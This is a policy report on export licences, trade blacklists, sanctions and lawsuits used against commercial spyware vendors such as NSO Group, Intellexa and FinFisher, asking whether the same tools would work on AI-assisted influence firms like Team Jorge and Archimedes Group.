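# Controls on Commercial Spyware and Whether They Would Work on AI Influence Firms

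## Spyware firms, influence firms and the legal tools used against them

Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell, mainly to governments, for secretly taking data from a target's phone or computer. Its makers and buyers defend it as a tool against crime and terrorism, but some governments have also used it on journalists, human rights workers and opposition politicians. In a related market, private companies called influence firms take money to shape opinion while hiding who is speaking or who is paying. A recent example is BlackCore, whose campaigns touched France, Angola and other countries.

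Since the early 2010s, governments, technology companies and victims have tried to restrain spyware vendors such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, with export licences, trade blacklists, financial sanctions, lawsuits and limits on government buying. They have used few of these tools against influence firms. Whether the tools would work there depends a good deal on what each kind of firm sells.

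### What a spyware vendor sells

A modern phone keeps each app in a "sandbox", which stops it from reading other apps' data. To get past it, a vendor needs an exploit chain, a series of programs that each use a flaw in the phone's software. Typically one runs the attacker's code on the phone, another breaks out of the sandbox and a last one gains full control. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the phone's defenders do not yet know about and so have not patched. The installed spyware collects messages, location and sound from the microphone, and sends them to servers that the customer controls. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a study by the company's team that follows state-backed hackers, reports that the team was tracking about 40 vendors. The vendor usually supplies the system, and the government customer picks the targets and writes the lure.

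In a leaked offer, Intellexa, a group of surveillance companies behind the Predator spyware, priced it at €8 million. For that, a government could run the spyware on ten phones at once, with up to 100 infections in all, inside its own country. Reaching phones with SIM cards from five more countries cost another €1.2 million, and an implant that survived a restart another €3 million. The price included installation at the customer's premises, training for its analysts and a year's maintenance, during which Intellexa promised a new exploit whenever a patch closed the old one.

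That maintenance clause matters for any attempt at control because the customer still needs the vendor after the sale. The vendor may also be able to see what the customer does. Leaked training videos described in Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) indicated that Intellexa could at that time log in remotely to its customers' systems, even those on government premises.

### What an influence firm sells

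An influence firm works through ordinary accounts on public platforms rather than flaws in phones, so no manufacturer can shut it out with a patch. It relies on inauthentic accounts, which pose as people or groups that do not exist or do not control them. The firm gives each account a persona, writes content for it, uses other accounts to comment on and share that content, and reports the results to the client.

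Influence operations used to take a lot of people. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published in The Regulatory Review, describes how operators of older networks had to run fake accounts by hand, and how their repetitive habits helped researchers and platforms spot them. Generative AI does much of the writing and can word every post differently, which removes some of that repetition. It does less to reduce other costs, such as obtaining accounts that platforms will not delete. Cheaper posts are also not necessarily more persuasive.

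Archimedes Group, a political consultancy in Tel Aviv, is an example of the trade before that change. The firm boasted that it could "change reality", according to CKPGToday's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections* (2019). On May 16, 2019, Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events from a network that it linked in part to Archimedes. The network focused on Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia. Its operators posed as locals, including local news organisations, and published purported leaks about politicians. Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* that about 2.8 million accounts followed the network's pages. The network had spent around $812,000 on Facebook ads, the first of them in December 2012, more than six years before the removal.

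Facebook banned the firm and its subsidiaries and sent it a cease and desist letter. Gleicher stressed that Facebook had acted because the network deceived people about who was behind it, not because of the content of its posts. The announcement did not name a client. Eleven of the pages had operated in Tunisia, where the investigative outlet Inkyfada examined the content of nearly all of them to work out whom they served. Inkyfada's *Who Profits from the Tunisian Facebook Pages Linked to Israel?* (2019) reported that one political candidate stood out. That is a reasonable inference from the posts, but much weaker evidence than a contract or a bank transfer. Attribution requires evidence of both which firm ran an operation and which client paid for it, and here only the firm was clear.

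Journalists got much closer to a seller in the case of Team Jorge. Between July and December 2022, reporters from Radio France, Haaretz and TheMarker, working with the Forbidden Stories consortium, posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to postpone or cancel an election. Their contact called himself Jorge and quoted a price of about €6 million. Andrzejewski (2023) identified him in *Team Jorge* as Tal Hanan, an Israeli former special forces soldier and security consultant. Hanan denied "any wrong doing".

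The main product Hanan showed was AIMS, a platform with more than 30,000 fake profiles that had accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon. In a demonstration for the reporters, he entered a few keywords and ordered ten negative tweets about Chad's government, and the software wrote them in twelve seconds. The tweets were clumsy (one complained of "the rule of President Brother Déby"), and current language models write much better ones. "One operator can hold 300 profiles," an associate said. At that rate, running all the profiles would take about 100 operators, which is roughly how many employees Hanan claimed to have. All of these figures come from a sales pitch, as does his claim to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns and won 27, which the reporters could not verify. The reporters did confirm that the accounts existed. They had AIMS spread a false rumour that a well-known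 emu had died, then followed the accounts that took part and found some 20 other campaigns on almost every continent.

They could not always identify the clients of those campaigns. A French media consultant who had worked on one story in Hanan's demonstration refused to name his client and said such deals pass through intermediaries "who do not themselves know who the final client is". In both markets, an intermediary is a broker, reseller or shell company between the maker of a product and its buyer.

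Team Jorge sold hacking as well as influence services. Hanan showed the reporters the inside of Gmail and Telegram accounts belonging to African officials. Israeli law bars the sale of hacking services to private buyers or for use in foreign political campaigns. According to Andrzejewski, this is why Hanan did not offer them through Demoman, the company he had registered with Israel's Ministry of Defense. The rule covers hacking, which the fake accounts did not require.

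### The five tools

Governments and courts have used five main legal tools against spyware vendors. The tools differ in who must obey them, and often that is someone other than the vendor.

| Tool | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The government of the exporting country | Exporters in that country | Selling a listed product, technology or service abroad without a permit |
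| Entity List | The US Commerce Department | Anyone, in any country, who handles items under US export rules | Supplying those items to a listed party without a licence |
| Blocking sanctions | The US Treasury | US persons, and anyone holding the party's property under US jurisdiction | Dealing with the named party or releasing its assets |
| Lawsuit | A court, when an injured company or person sues | The defendant | The conduct that the court's order covers; the court can also award damages |
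| Purchasing limit | A government | Its own agencies | Buying or using certain products |

Export licensing was the first of these tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (now 42) that coordinate their export lists, added "intrusion software" to its dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and military or security uses. The European Union wrote similar controls into its own regulation in 2021, as the London policy institute Chatham House recounts. Each government still decides its own licences, which is awkward because the same states host the vendors, license their exports and buy their products, as Korzak (2026) points out in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*. Some intermediaries have further weakened licensing by arranging sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026) in *Policymakers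 Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*.

The Entity List restricts what a firm can obtain, but not what it can sell. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added NSO Group and three other companies in November 2021 through its rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021). Suppliers then needed a licence to provide them with any item covered by US export rules, without exception, and the bureau would review applications with a presumption of refusal. This can seriously harm a company that relies on American computers and software, but it does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from investing in it. In early 2025, the US firm Integrity Partners invested in Saito Tech, the spyware vendor better known as Candiru, which had been listed since 2021. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) calls this an enforcement gap.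 People often call the listing a sanction, as Google's study does, which blurs the difference between export restrictions and financial sanctions.

Blocking sanctions go further. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a person or company on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, it freezes whatever they hold under US jurisdiction and bars US persons from nearly all business with them. In March 2024 the Treasury listed two people and five entities (*Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium*, 2024). The sanctions also cover any company that blocked parties own by half or more, as the law firm Willkie (2024) explained after further spyware designations that September. The Entity List currently doesn't extend to such companies. While a rule on affiliates is suspended, its restrictions apply only to the names and addresses on the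 list, according to the law firm Fenwick's note *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. A listed firm's unlisted sister company can therefore keep buying.

Companies and individuals can sue spyware firms without waiting for a government to act. WhatsApp sued NSO Group and won, and people whose phones had carried Pegasus have also sued. Carlos Dada, who directs the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, brought a case in California with 14 colleagues after forensic researchers found the spyware on staff phones. Dada hopes the case will force NSO Group to reveal which state targeted them. Courts can compel firms to hand over documents, while reporters and platforms cannot, so a suit may reveal who was responsible even if the plaintiffs never receive any money. Facebook's cease and desist letter to Archimedes was only a demand and could not compel the firm to disclose anything.

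A purchasing limit places no obligations on the vendor. In 2023 a US executive order stopped federal agencies from using certain kinds of spyware, but the firms that made it remained free to sell to everyone else. How much such a limit hurts a vendor depends on how much it wants that government as a customer.

### Judging whether a control worked

A control can work at four levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. It can cut the named firm's money and customers, change the number of vendors in the market or the countries they work from, reduce the harm to targets, and keep working when governments change.

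The named firm's finances are the easiest evidence to observe but also the most misleading, because a bankruptcy is good evidence about one company and poor evidence about the trade. FinFisher and Hacking Team, two European vendors at the centre of the early scandals, have gone out of business, but Korzak notes that others took their place, and Graham and colleagues list Hacking Team as now operating under the name Memento Labs. Tal Dilian founded the surveillance company Circles, which was sold in 2014 and later merged into NSO Group, and then started Intellexa in 2019. A British intelligence assessment in 2023 found that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade. When one vendor fails, its customers still have budgets and its engineers still have skills.

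Graham and colleagues traced 561 entities in the spyware market across 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, up from 435 in their previous edition. Only 43 of the 130 additions dated from 2024, and the rest were older entities that the researchers had newly found. Only four of the 130 were vendors; the others were mostly individuals, investors and partners. The researchers also counted an entity as active in 2024 if they found neither signs of activity nor a record of closure, which probably overstates the survival rate. Their data is better evidence that the market did not visibly shrink after several years of American pressure than that it boomed.

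The controls are meant to reduce harm to targets, and the evidence that they do so is not encouraging. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributed more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google began tracking them. The count includes only detected attacks, and it measures capability in circulation, not the number of victims. More direct evidence comes from Amnesty International's *Journalism under attack* (2026), which found that Predator was still operating in 2025, after public exposure, criminal investigations and sanctions. Harm from influence firms is harder to assess, because a hacked phone can hold forensic traces, while a campaign leaves posts and follower counts, which may not reflect real people. Facebook found, for example, that some of the accounts showing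 interest in the Archimedes network's events were fake.

How long a measure lasts depends on who can undo it. The Commerce Department can take a firm off the Entity List and the Treasury can lift a sanction (both are called delisting), and a new president can revoke an executive order. An administration can also suspend its own rules. The rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms took effect in September 2025, and the Commerce Department suspended it that November for a year. Its latest notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027.

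## Export licences for spyware under Wassenaar, EU and Israeli rules

Export licensing acts before a sale, whereas sanctions and lawsuits usually follow a scandal. A vendor that wants to supply a listed product abroad must tell its own government what the product is, who will use it and for what, and then wait for a decision. In principle, this gives the state a record of the trade and a veto over each deal. A few governments hold most of that power because spyware manufacturers are concentrated in a few countries. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted 43 manufacturers in 18 states, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India.

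### What the Wassenaar list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and cannot grant licences or punish exporters. Its members maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use items. Any member may propose an addition, which all members must agree to and then write into their own laws. Members tell one another which dual-use licences they have refused for sales to non-members. At least 22 states outside the arrangement also apply the dual-use list.

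The 2013 additions covered two kinds of surveillance product and followed reports that Western companies had supplied governments accused of abuses around the Arab Spring. The less contentious entry covers systems that monitor internet traffic, extract and index its content, search it by details such as a name or email address, and map who is in contact with whom. The other concerns intrusion software, which the members defined as software designed or modified to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, in order to extract or change data or take control. This entry covers the systems that generate, deliver and send commands to intrusion software, but not the software itself. For a product like Predator, that means it covers the equipment on the customer's premises but not the implant on the target's phone, so a journalist who carries an infected phone across a border is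 not exporting a controlled item.

The list now has five surveillance entries. One from 2012 covers equipment such as IMSI catchers, which imitate phone masts to identify and intercept nearby phones, and two from 2019 cover police monitoring software and tools for extracting data from devices. All five define products by technical characteristics, so a product that falls short of the technical threshold is not covered. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of companies selling forensic tools abroad without a licence because the tools fell below the threshold. They also object to the label "dual-use", since manufacturers design these products solely for police and intelligence agencies. The label matters because Wassenaar's guidance on conventional weapons recommends that exporting states consider the risk of human rights violations, while its guidance on dual-use items has no equivalent recommendation.

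### The dispute over security research

The definition of intrusion software describes what a tool does, and people who defend computers use tools that do the same things. In penetration testing, a company hires specialists to attack its own systems, and their software also has to avoid detection and defeat protections. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign product may need to send its maker code that exploits the flaw, and sending code abroad can count as an export. The consent of the device's owner separates these people from spyware customers. The 2013 definition left out consent, but the 2023 US executive order on government use of spyware included it.

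These objections delayed American adoption of the new controls for years. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement them. Industry, security researchers and non-governmental organisations attacked the proposed rules as too broad (Korzak 2025, *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*). The government dropped the proposal the same year and went back to Wassenaar to change the text. Amendments in 2016 and 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure (reporting software flaws so that they can be fixed) and cyber incident response. The department adopted the amended controls in 2021, with a licence exception that lets exporters send items for legitimate cybersecurity work to most destinations.

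The researchers won much of what they wanted, but the 2017 notes do not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools or exploits, and some governments appear to use the controls to require licences for the more advanced kinds. That is defensible, because attackers can repurpose some of these tools, but it leaves defenders with some of the burden they complained about.

The delay also did harm, though probably less through direct sales than the eight-year gap suggests. Bromley and Maletta found only one spyware manufacturer in the United States, so few American vendors can have benefited. The damage to policy was greater. Korzak argues that the quarrel muted the original human rights concerns in the American debate and held up international progress for several years.

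### The EU regulation and its licence figures

The EU was home to many more of the spyware companies and wrote the 2013 Wassenaar entries into its own control list fairly quickly. Its 2021 dual-use regulation went beyond Wassenaar. It applies directly in every member state, although national authorities still decide on licences. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed to watch people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. An item can meet that definition without appearing on any list.

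This allows the regulation's catch-all, Article 5, to require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if its buyer may intend it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The process starts when the licensing authority warns the exporter of the risk, or when the exporter discovers it through its own checks and must notify the authority. In principle this solves the problem of products that fall below a technical threshold, but governments have hardly tried it. Bromley and Maletta found no report of an authority or an exporter starting the process.

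A separate clause lets a government require licences for unlisted surveillance items as a standing rule, but only five member states had used it by October 2024. According to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Bulgarian law requires a licence for unlisted items when the catch-all's conditions are met. The exporter's own checks are the weak point, because a vendor that checks its customer closely may lose the sale.

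The regulation also lets a vendor in one member state supply the police of another without a licence. It requires licences for transfers between member states only for the most sensitive goods, which are listed in a special annex, and the five surveillance entries are not in it. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament reported that some governments in the EU had used spyware against critics and opponents for purely political purposes.

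Authorities must take the EU's arms export criteria into account when deciding on licences for sales to armed forces or internal security forces outside the EU. These criteria call for refusal where there is a clear risk that the buyer would use an item to commit repression or, since April 2025, to "facilitate" it. The addition is important for spyware because the software usually finds or exposes people whom others then arrest or torture.

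The EU publishes more about its licensing decisions than most exporters do. The table below adds up the categories that Bromley and Maletta compiled for 2015 to 2022. The later totals come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and the 2024 figure for intrusion software comes from Mulassano (2026), in *Dual-use goods*.

| Year | Licences for surveillance items | Licences for intrusion software | Refusals, all surveillance items |
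|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 115 | 7 | no figure |
| 2016 | 139 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 192 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 160 | 13 | no figure |
| 2019 | 44 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 37 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 115 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 288 (applications) | 20 (applications) | 37 |
| 2023 | 330 | no figure | 20 |
| 2024 | 293 | 18 (applications) | 13 |

In 2017 European authorities refused 13 licence applications for intrusion software and granted 16, and in 2019 they refused almost twice as many surveillance licences as they granted. By 2024 refusals had fallen to about 4% of decisions. The authorities may have become more lenient, or exporters may have learned which applications are hopeless and stopped making them.

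The figures are not enough to settle this, partly because the reporting has changed. For example, only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance items for 2022. Telecommunications interception systems, which have little to do with spyware, accounted for 233 of the 320 applications in 2024, and the intrusion software column may include penetration-testing tools. Most importantly, the totals do not identify the buyers, and one sale to a government that jails its critics can matter more than a hundred sales to ordinary police forces.

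### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Hacking Team of Milan was one of the companies whose sales prompted the 2013 controls. In 2015 a hacker published its internal files, and the next year the Italian government revoked its global export licence, a type that can cover several products and destinations. Hacking Team then had to apply for an individual licence, which covers a single buyer, for each sale outside the EU. This slowed its business and exposed each customer to official scrutiny, but the firm survived as Memento Labs.

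Germany went further with FinFisher, the Munich maker of FinSpy. In the summer of 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for people attending anti-government demonstrations. Four NGOs filed a joint criminal complaint, according to WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023). ECCHR, a human rights legal organisation in Berlin, gives the chronology. Prosecutors opened an investigation in July 2019 and authorised searches of offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020. They also seized the companies' accounts. The group stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four of its managers with deliberately selling surveillance software outside the EU without the required licences. They allege that the buyer was Turkey's intelligence services.

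The case shows licensing at its strongest, although no authority had stopped the alleged sale. Because the law required a licence, selling without one was a crime, and prosecutors could search offices and seize money. The seizure forced the firm to close. But almost six years passed between when the software appeared in Turkey and when charges were brought, and the investigation began with outsiders who had found the software in use.

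FinFisher also shows how a firm can avoid export licensing. After controls on intrusion software were introduced, the company reportedly moved that work to offices in states outside Wassenaar. Other companies stayed and complied. One European maker of network surveillance systems even saw the controls as an advantage because they could bring political and economic support from its government.

### Israeli licensing

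Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, but it has written the Wassenaar dual-use list into its own controls. Korzak notes that Israel's rules on intrusion software are less stringent than those Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. The Defense Export Control Agency (DECA), part of the Ministry of Defense, administers the main statute, the Defense Export Control Law of 2007.

Israeli law regulates defence exports from the marketing stage. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of the Ministry of Defense's Supervision and Control* (2025), Israeli citizens, residents and companies need a marketing licence to promote or broker a defence export. The export itself also needs a licence. In November 2025 DECA fined a defence exporter 355,950 shekels for signing a memorandum of understanding with a foreign company without the right marketing licences, according to the law firm Shibolet's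 *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026).

DECA's supervision of intermediaries is much weaker. The State Comptroller found that the ministry did not monitor which agents promoted defence sales and did not require exporters to provide information about them. In one deal that began in 2020, officials learned of the agent and his high fee by chance. The audit covered defence exports in general, but the gap matters for spyware too.

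The largest known change in Israeli policy came in 2021. That July, an international group of journalists reported that governments had used Pegasus on reporters, officials and activists, and Israel then reviewed its export policy. In November, the financial newspaper Calcalist reported that the list of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools had been cut from 102 to 37 (Orbach, 2021, *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE*). The new list omitted Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had reportedly bought from NSO Group. The remaining countries listed in Israel Hayom's *Israel to limit sale of cyber technology to dozens of countries* are mostly European, along with the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Hungary and Poland are not among them.

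India stayed on the list despite reports that it too had used Pegasus, so the list was not limited to countries with a clean record. MediaNama, an Indian news site, reported that the ministry declined to specify its policy but said it allowed exports only for fighting crime and terror. Unlike the EU, Israel does not publish figures for surveillance licences, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied the list or how many sales it stopped.

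A bill that the Ministry of Economy published for comment in March 2026 would tighten controls on civil dual-use exports, which the ministry oversees. It would require licences for brokering, transshipment and technical assistance, and company officers could face criminal penalties. It also contains a catch-all for unlisted items, which Shibolet describes as covering concerns about weapons of mass destruction, sanctions evasion and terrorism. That description does not include internal repression, the main concern of the EU's Article 5. The bill would probably add little to DECA's control over a system sold to an intelligence service, because it deals with civil exports.

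### The licensing state's interest in the sale

One explanation for the weaknesses of licensing is that a government will not refuse a sale it wants. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Israel. Racheli Chen, director of the Defense Export Control Agency, lists human rights among the considerations in licensing, but the agency's *Message from Director* also calls defence exports a "strategic asset" that "broadens political influence". Sheniak argues in *Bringing Technology Back into Spyware Regulations* that most governments regard spyware as legitimate and that supplying it can give the exporting state diplomatic leverage. Greece is a European example. Its government admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar.

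Diplomatic interest did not always protect a sale. In 2021 Israel cut the number of countries its cyber companies could sell to, dropping Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Min. limits countries Israeli cyber companies can sell to post-NSO* pointed out that the first two were new Israeli allies and Saudi Arabia an unofficial one. Industry insiders called the change a "major blow".

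The new list appeared in the same month that the US blacklisted NSO Group, so Israel's interest in its reputation and its relations with Washington had probably come to outweigh its interest in these buyers, though this is not proven. Governments do follow their interests when they license spyware, but outside pressure can change those interests.

Some failures have little to do with the state's wishes. German prosecutors allege that FinFisher evaded the state by selling without a licence. Smaller states may lack the forensic skills to police software that a company can send over the internet. Bromley and Maletta explain that it is also unsettled how the rules apply when the vendor keeps the software on its own servers and the customer only logs in. Germany dealt with a related problem in 2015 by controlling technical support for surveillance tools already exported. With such a rule, a government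 could cut off a customer's supply of new exploits after the original sale. The EU did not adopt it, and licensing a service would be even harder with influence firms.

Korzak argues that Wassenaar covers only a small subset of spyware technologies and leaves out important states, and that companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Bromley and Maletta are more positive and credit export controls and sanctions with "significant results". They calculate that 95% of the companies making surveillance tools are based in the 64 or more states that apply the Wassenaar list, but only 68% are in states that have committed to using export controls against human rights abuses. On those numbers, missing members explain less of the problem than how governments use the powers they already have. All three call for better licensing data, without which nobody can compare decisions between authorities.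 Bromley and Maletta also acknowledge that approving some spyware sales can make the whole trade look legitimate, a risk that better data would not remove.

Sheniak thinks a plain yes or no is too crude for licensing decisions. He proposes grading tools by features such as how many targets they can follow at once, whether they work remotely and whether they rely on unknown flaws, and combining the grade with an assessment of the buyer's courts, laws and politics. Some licences could then restrict a tool to the buyer's own territory. Vendors can already impose such limits, as Intellexa did in its leaked offer. A licensing authority could require them too, but it would need access to the system after delivery to know whether the vendor had later lifted them.

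## NSO Group on the US Entity List

Israel's licensing rules decide where NSO Group may sell. On November 4, 2021, the US Commerce Department also limited what the company could buy by adding it to the Entity List, along with another Israeli vendor, Candiru, and a Russian and a Singaporean company that the department accused of trafficking in hacking tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the two Israeli firms had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, and some of those governments had pursued dissidents beyond their own borders.

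Officials needed only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the two firms' activities ran against US national security or foreign policy. They did not have to prove that either firm had broken a law. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, makes that judgement by majority vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security referred to "investigative information" in its rule but published none of it.

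NSO was an unusual target, as the United States had listed few companies from friendly countries such as Israel. It had traditionally used the list against companies suspected of breaking export or sanctions rules, though it added Chinese companies over human rights abuses in 2019 (Capito, Van Grack and Wren, *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware*, 2021). Israel's Ministry of Defense, which had to approve NSO's sales, got less than an hour's notice, according to *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Israeli officials were reportedly furious. The State Department said it was not acting against the countries where the firms were based, but the listing still reflected badly on the ministry that had licensed the sales.

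### What the listing forbids and what it allows

The restriction applies to American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain them or derive from them. A German dealer who wants to resell an American server to NSO needs a US licence, just as a dealer in Texas would, and should expect a refusal.

Capito and colleagues expected this to hurt NSO much less than it had hurt Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the United States listed in 2019. Huawei relied to some extent on chips made with American technology, while a spyware vendor might find other suppliers. Capito and colleagues thought the listing could also put off investors. Other companies may add to the damage by avoiding NSO even when the law does not require it. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former senior Commerce official, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that many companies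 avoid listed firms completely because they do not want the legal costs or the risk of an accidental violation.

The listing does not restrict NSO's sales, or investment in and lending to the company. An American police force could have bought Pegasus the day after the listing took effect, although anyone sending NSO American equipment for the job would have needed a licence. The main legal obstacle to federal purchases is the 2023 executive order. The 2021 entry is also narrow, listing the name "NSO Group" and an address in Herzliya, near Tel Aviv, but not the holding companies above it, such as Q Cyber.

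### Debt, customers and staff

NSO was short of money before the listing. In 2019 its co-founders Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie bought the company back from a California investment firm, with backing from the London fund Novalpina Capital, in a deal that reportedly valued it at $1 billion. *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022) reports that Novalpina borrowed $500 million for the purchase and placed the debt in a holding company above NSO. The loan was about twice NSO's estimated 2018 revenue.

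In 2020 NSO's revenue fell, it paid money out to shareholders, and more cash left the company than came in, according to the credit rating agency Moody's (Bloomberg, 2021). By June 2021 NSO had $29 million in unrestricted cash and had used up its $30 million bank credit line. Moody's lowered the company's rating from B2 to B3, near the bottom of the scale, before the US listing.

The listing then arrived in the middle of several other blows.

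| Date | Events | NSO's finances and staff |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | International media consortium reports abuses of Pegasus | New customer bookings stop, according to a later court filing |
| November 2021 | US listing; appeals court rejects NSO's claim of immunity from WhatsApp's lawsuit; Apple sues; Israel cuts its list of permitted buyers | Moody's lowers the rating two notches to Caa2; traders quote a loan of more than $300 million at 70 cents on the dollar |
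| December 2021 | News breaks that Pegasus had targeted US embassy staff in Uganda | The same loan falls to about 50 cents |
| August 2022 | Hulio steps down as chief executive | 100 of 700 to 750 employees lose their jobs |
| 2023 and 2024 | US executive order restricts federal purchases (2023) | Losses of $9 million and $12 million |

The strongest evidence that the listing affected NSO comes from its lenders. The 70-cent quote, which Bloomberg's *Spyware Firm NSO Drops Deeper Into Distress After CEO Exit* (2021) reported as an all-time low, came eight days after the listing. The incoming chief executive had just resigned, citing "special circumstances", so the listing probably caused his departure too. Moody's warned that the new US restrictions could make it harder for NSO to recover. The later fall to 50 cents is harder to attribute to the listing, because Apple's lawsuit, the Israeli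 cuts and the Uganda reports all came between the two quotes.

The listing cannot have caused the halt in new bookings, which began four months earlier. The claim that bookings halted comes from London court filings by Berkeley Research Group (BRG), the consultancy that Novalpina's investors had brought in to run the fund after removing its founders. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that was part of the Pegasus investigation, BRG also called the shares in NSO "valueless". NSO rejected the filings and said its products were still in strong demand. BRG was not neutral, because it was suing Novalpina's founders at the time.

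Other court papers suggest the halt was partly BRG's own choice. In a separate case in Tel Aviv, lawyers for NSO's creditors complained that BRG's approach had "foreclosed the Company from accepting any new customers". BRG's lawyers replied that the only new potential Pegasus bookings since July had come from "elevated risk customers", meaning countries with questionable human rights records, and that BRG would not approve those sales without proper internal review. BRG also said NSO had to address the problems that had led to the blacklisting. The listing seems to have strengthened a cautious owner's case for refusing business that the press reports had already made toxic.

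The creditors instead pressed NSO to keep selling, including to the riskier governments. This is a side effect of financial pressure on a vendor with large debts, because the worse its finances become, the more it needs the customers that the pressure was meant to cut off. NSO's majority owner resisted, but another owner might not have.

Existing customers kept paying for a while. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that NSO expected sales of about $230 million in 2021, only 8% less than in 2018. Globes' *NSO lays off 100, CEO Shalev Hulio steps down* attributed the later layoffs to the downturn in the technology industry and the Israeli defence ministry's tighter supervision of exports. That fits how the two controls work, since only an Israeli refusal ends a sale outright.

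The listing very likely turned NSO's heavy debt into a crisis of confidence and probably lowered the price anyone would pay for the company, but it did not create the debt or start the loss of new customers. The public figures are not enough to separate the later damage caused by the listing from that caused by Israeli licensing, partly because the two were connected. It seems likely that the listing helped push Israel into cutting its list of permitted buyers, in which case it also indirectly caused some of the sales lost to Israeli licensing.

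### Selling a blacklisted company

NSO was cheap and in trouble, which attracted buyers, including some who wanted to change it. In January 2022 a Delaware company called Integrity Labs proposed to invest $300 million, take control and limit NSO's customers to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two American funds had also discussed shutting down Pegasus. Either plan would have done more for the people Pegasus was used against than any ban on selling servers to NSO, but neither went ahead.

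The most serious bid came from L3Harris, a US defence contractor that held exploratory talks with NSO in 2022. The Times of Israel's *US intelligence officials backed contractor's purchase of scandal-ridden NSO* covered a report that the bid had support inside American intelligence. The White House opposed it. According to Access Now's *Stop the deal* (2022), a senior official said the deal would raise "serious counterintelligence and security concerns" and would not automatically take NSO off the list. L3Harris ended the talks that July. The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025) described the worry that, because Israel's defence ministry approves all of NSO's contracts, it might learn how American agencies were using NSO's software.

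The White House could stop the purchase without a legal ban because a defence contractor depends on the US government's goodwill. A month later Hulio stepped down as chief executive to look for another buyer and try to persuade Washington to lift the listing.

American investors did buy NSO in 2025, while it was still on the list. They were led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer with no comparable defence business to protect, and a different administration was in office. In November 2025 NSO announced that its three founders no longer held any stake and that its new executive chairman was David Friedman, Donald Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and first-term ambassador to Israel. Smalley reports in *Former Trump official named NSO Group executive chairman* that Friedman wanted to win business from US government agencies. Chief executive Yaron Shohat stepped down in early 2026, and Lavie,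 the former majority owner, also left.

### Years of lobbying

NSO's leaders have sent mixed signals about how much the listing matters. The company has pursued American government customers while on the list. When Friedman spoke publicly of a "meaningful setback", he meant a court order that bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. But Kabri writes in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that executives hoped the sale to Americans would help get NSO off the list and let it resume operations in the United States.

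NSO's lobbying spending also suggests that the listing hurts the company. According to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, NSO paid at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 and at least $190,000 more in 2025. He counts more than fifteen lobbying, law and public relations firms that NSO has reportedly hired since 2018. NSO paid some of the fees before it was listed, and some of the work had other aims, so the total overstates what it spent on getting off the list. The total is still large for a company that lost $21 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

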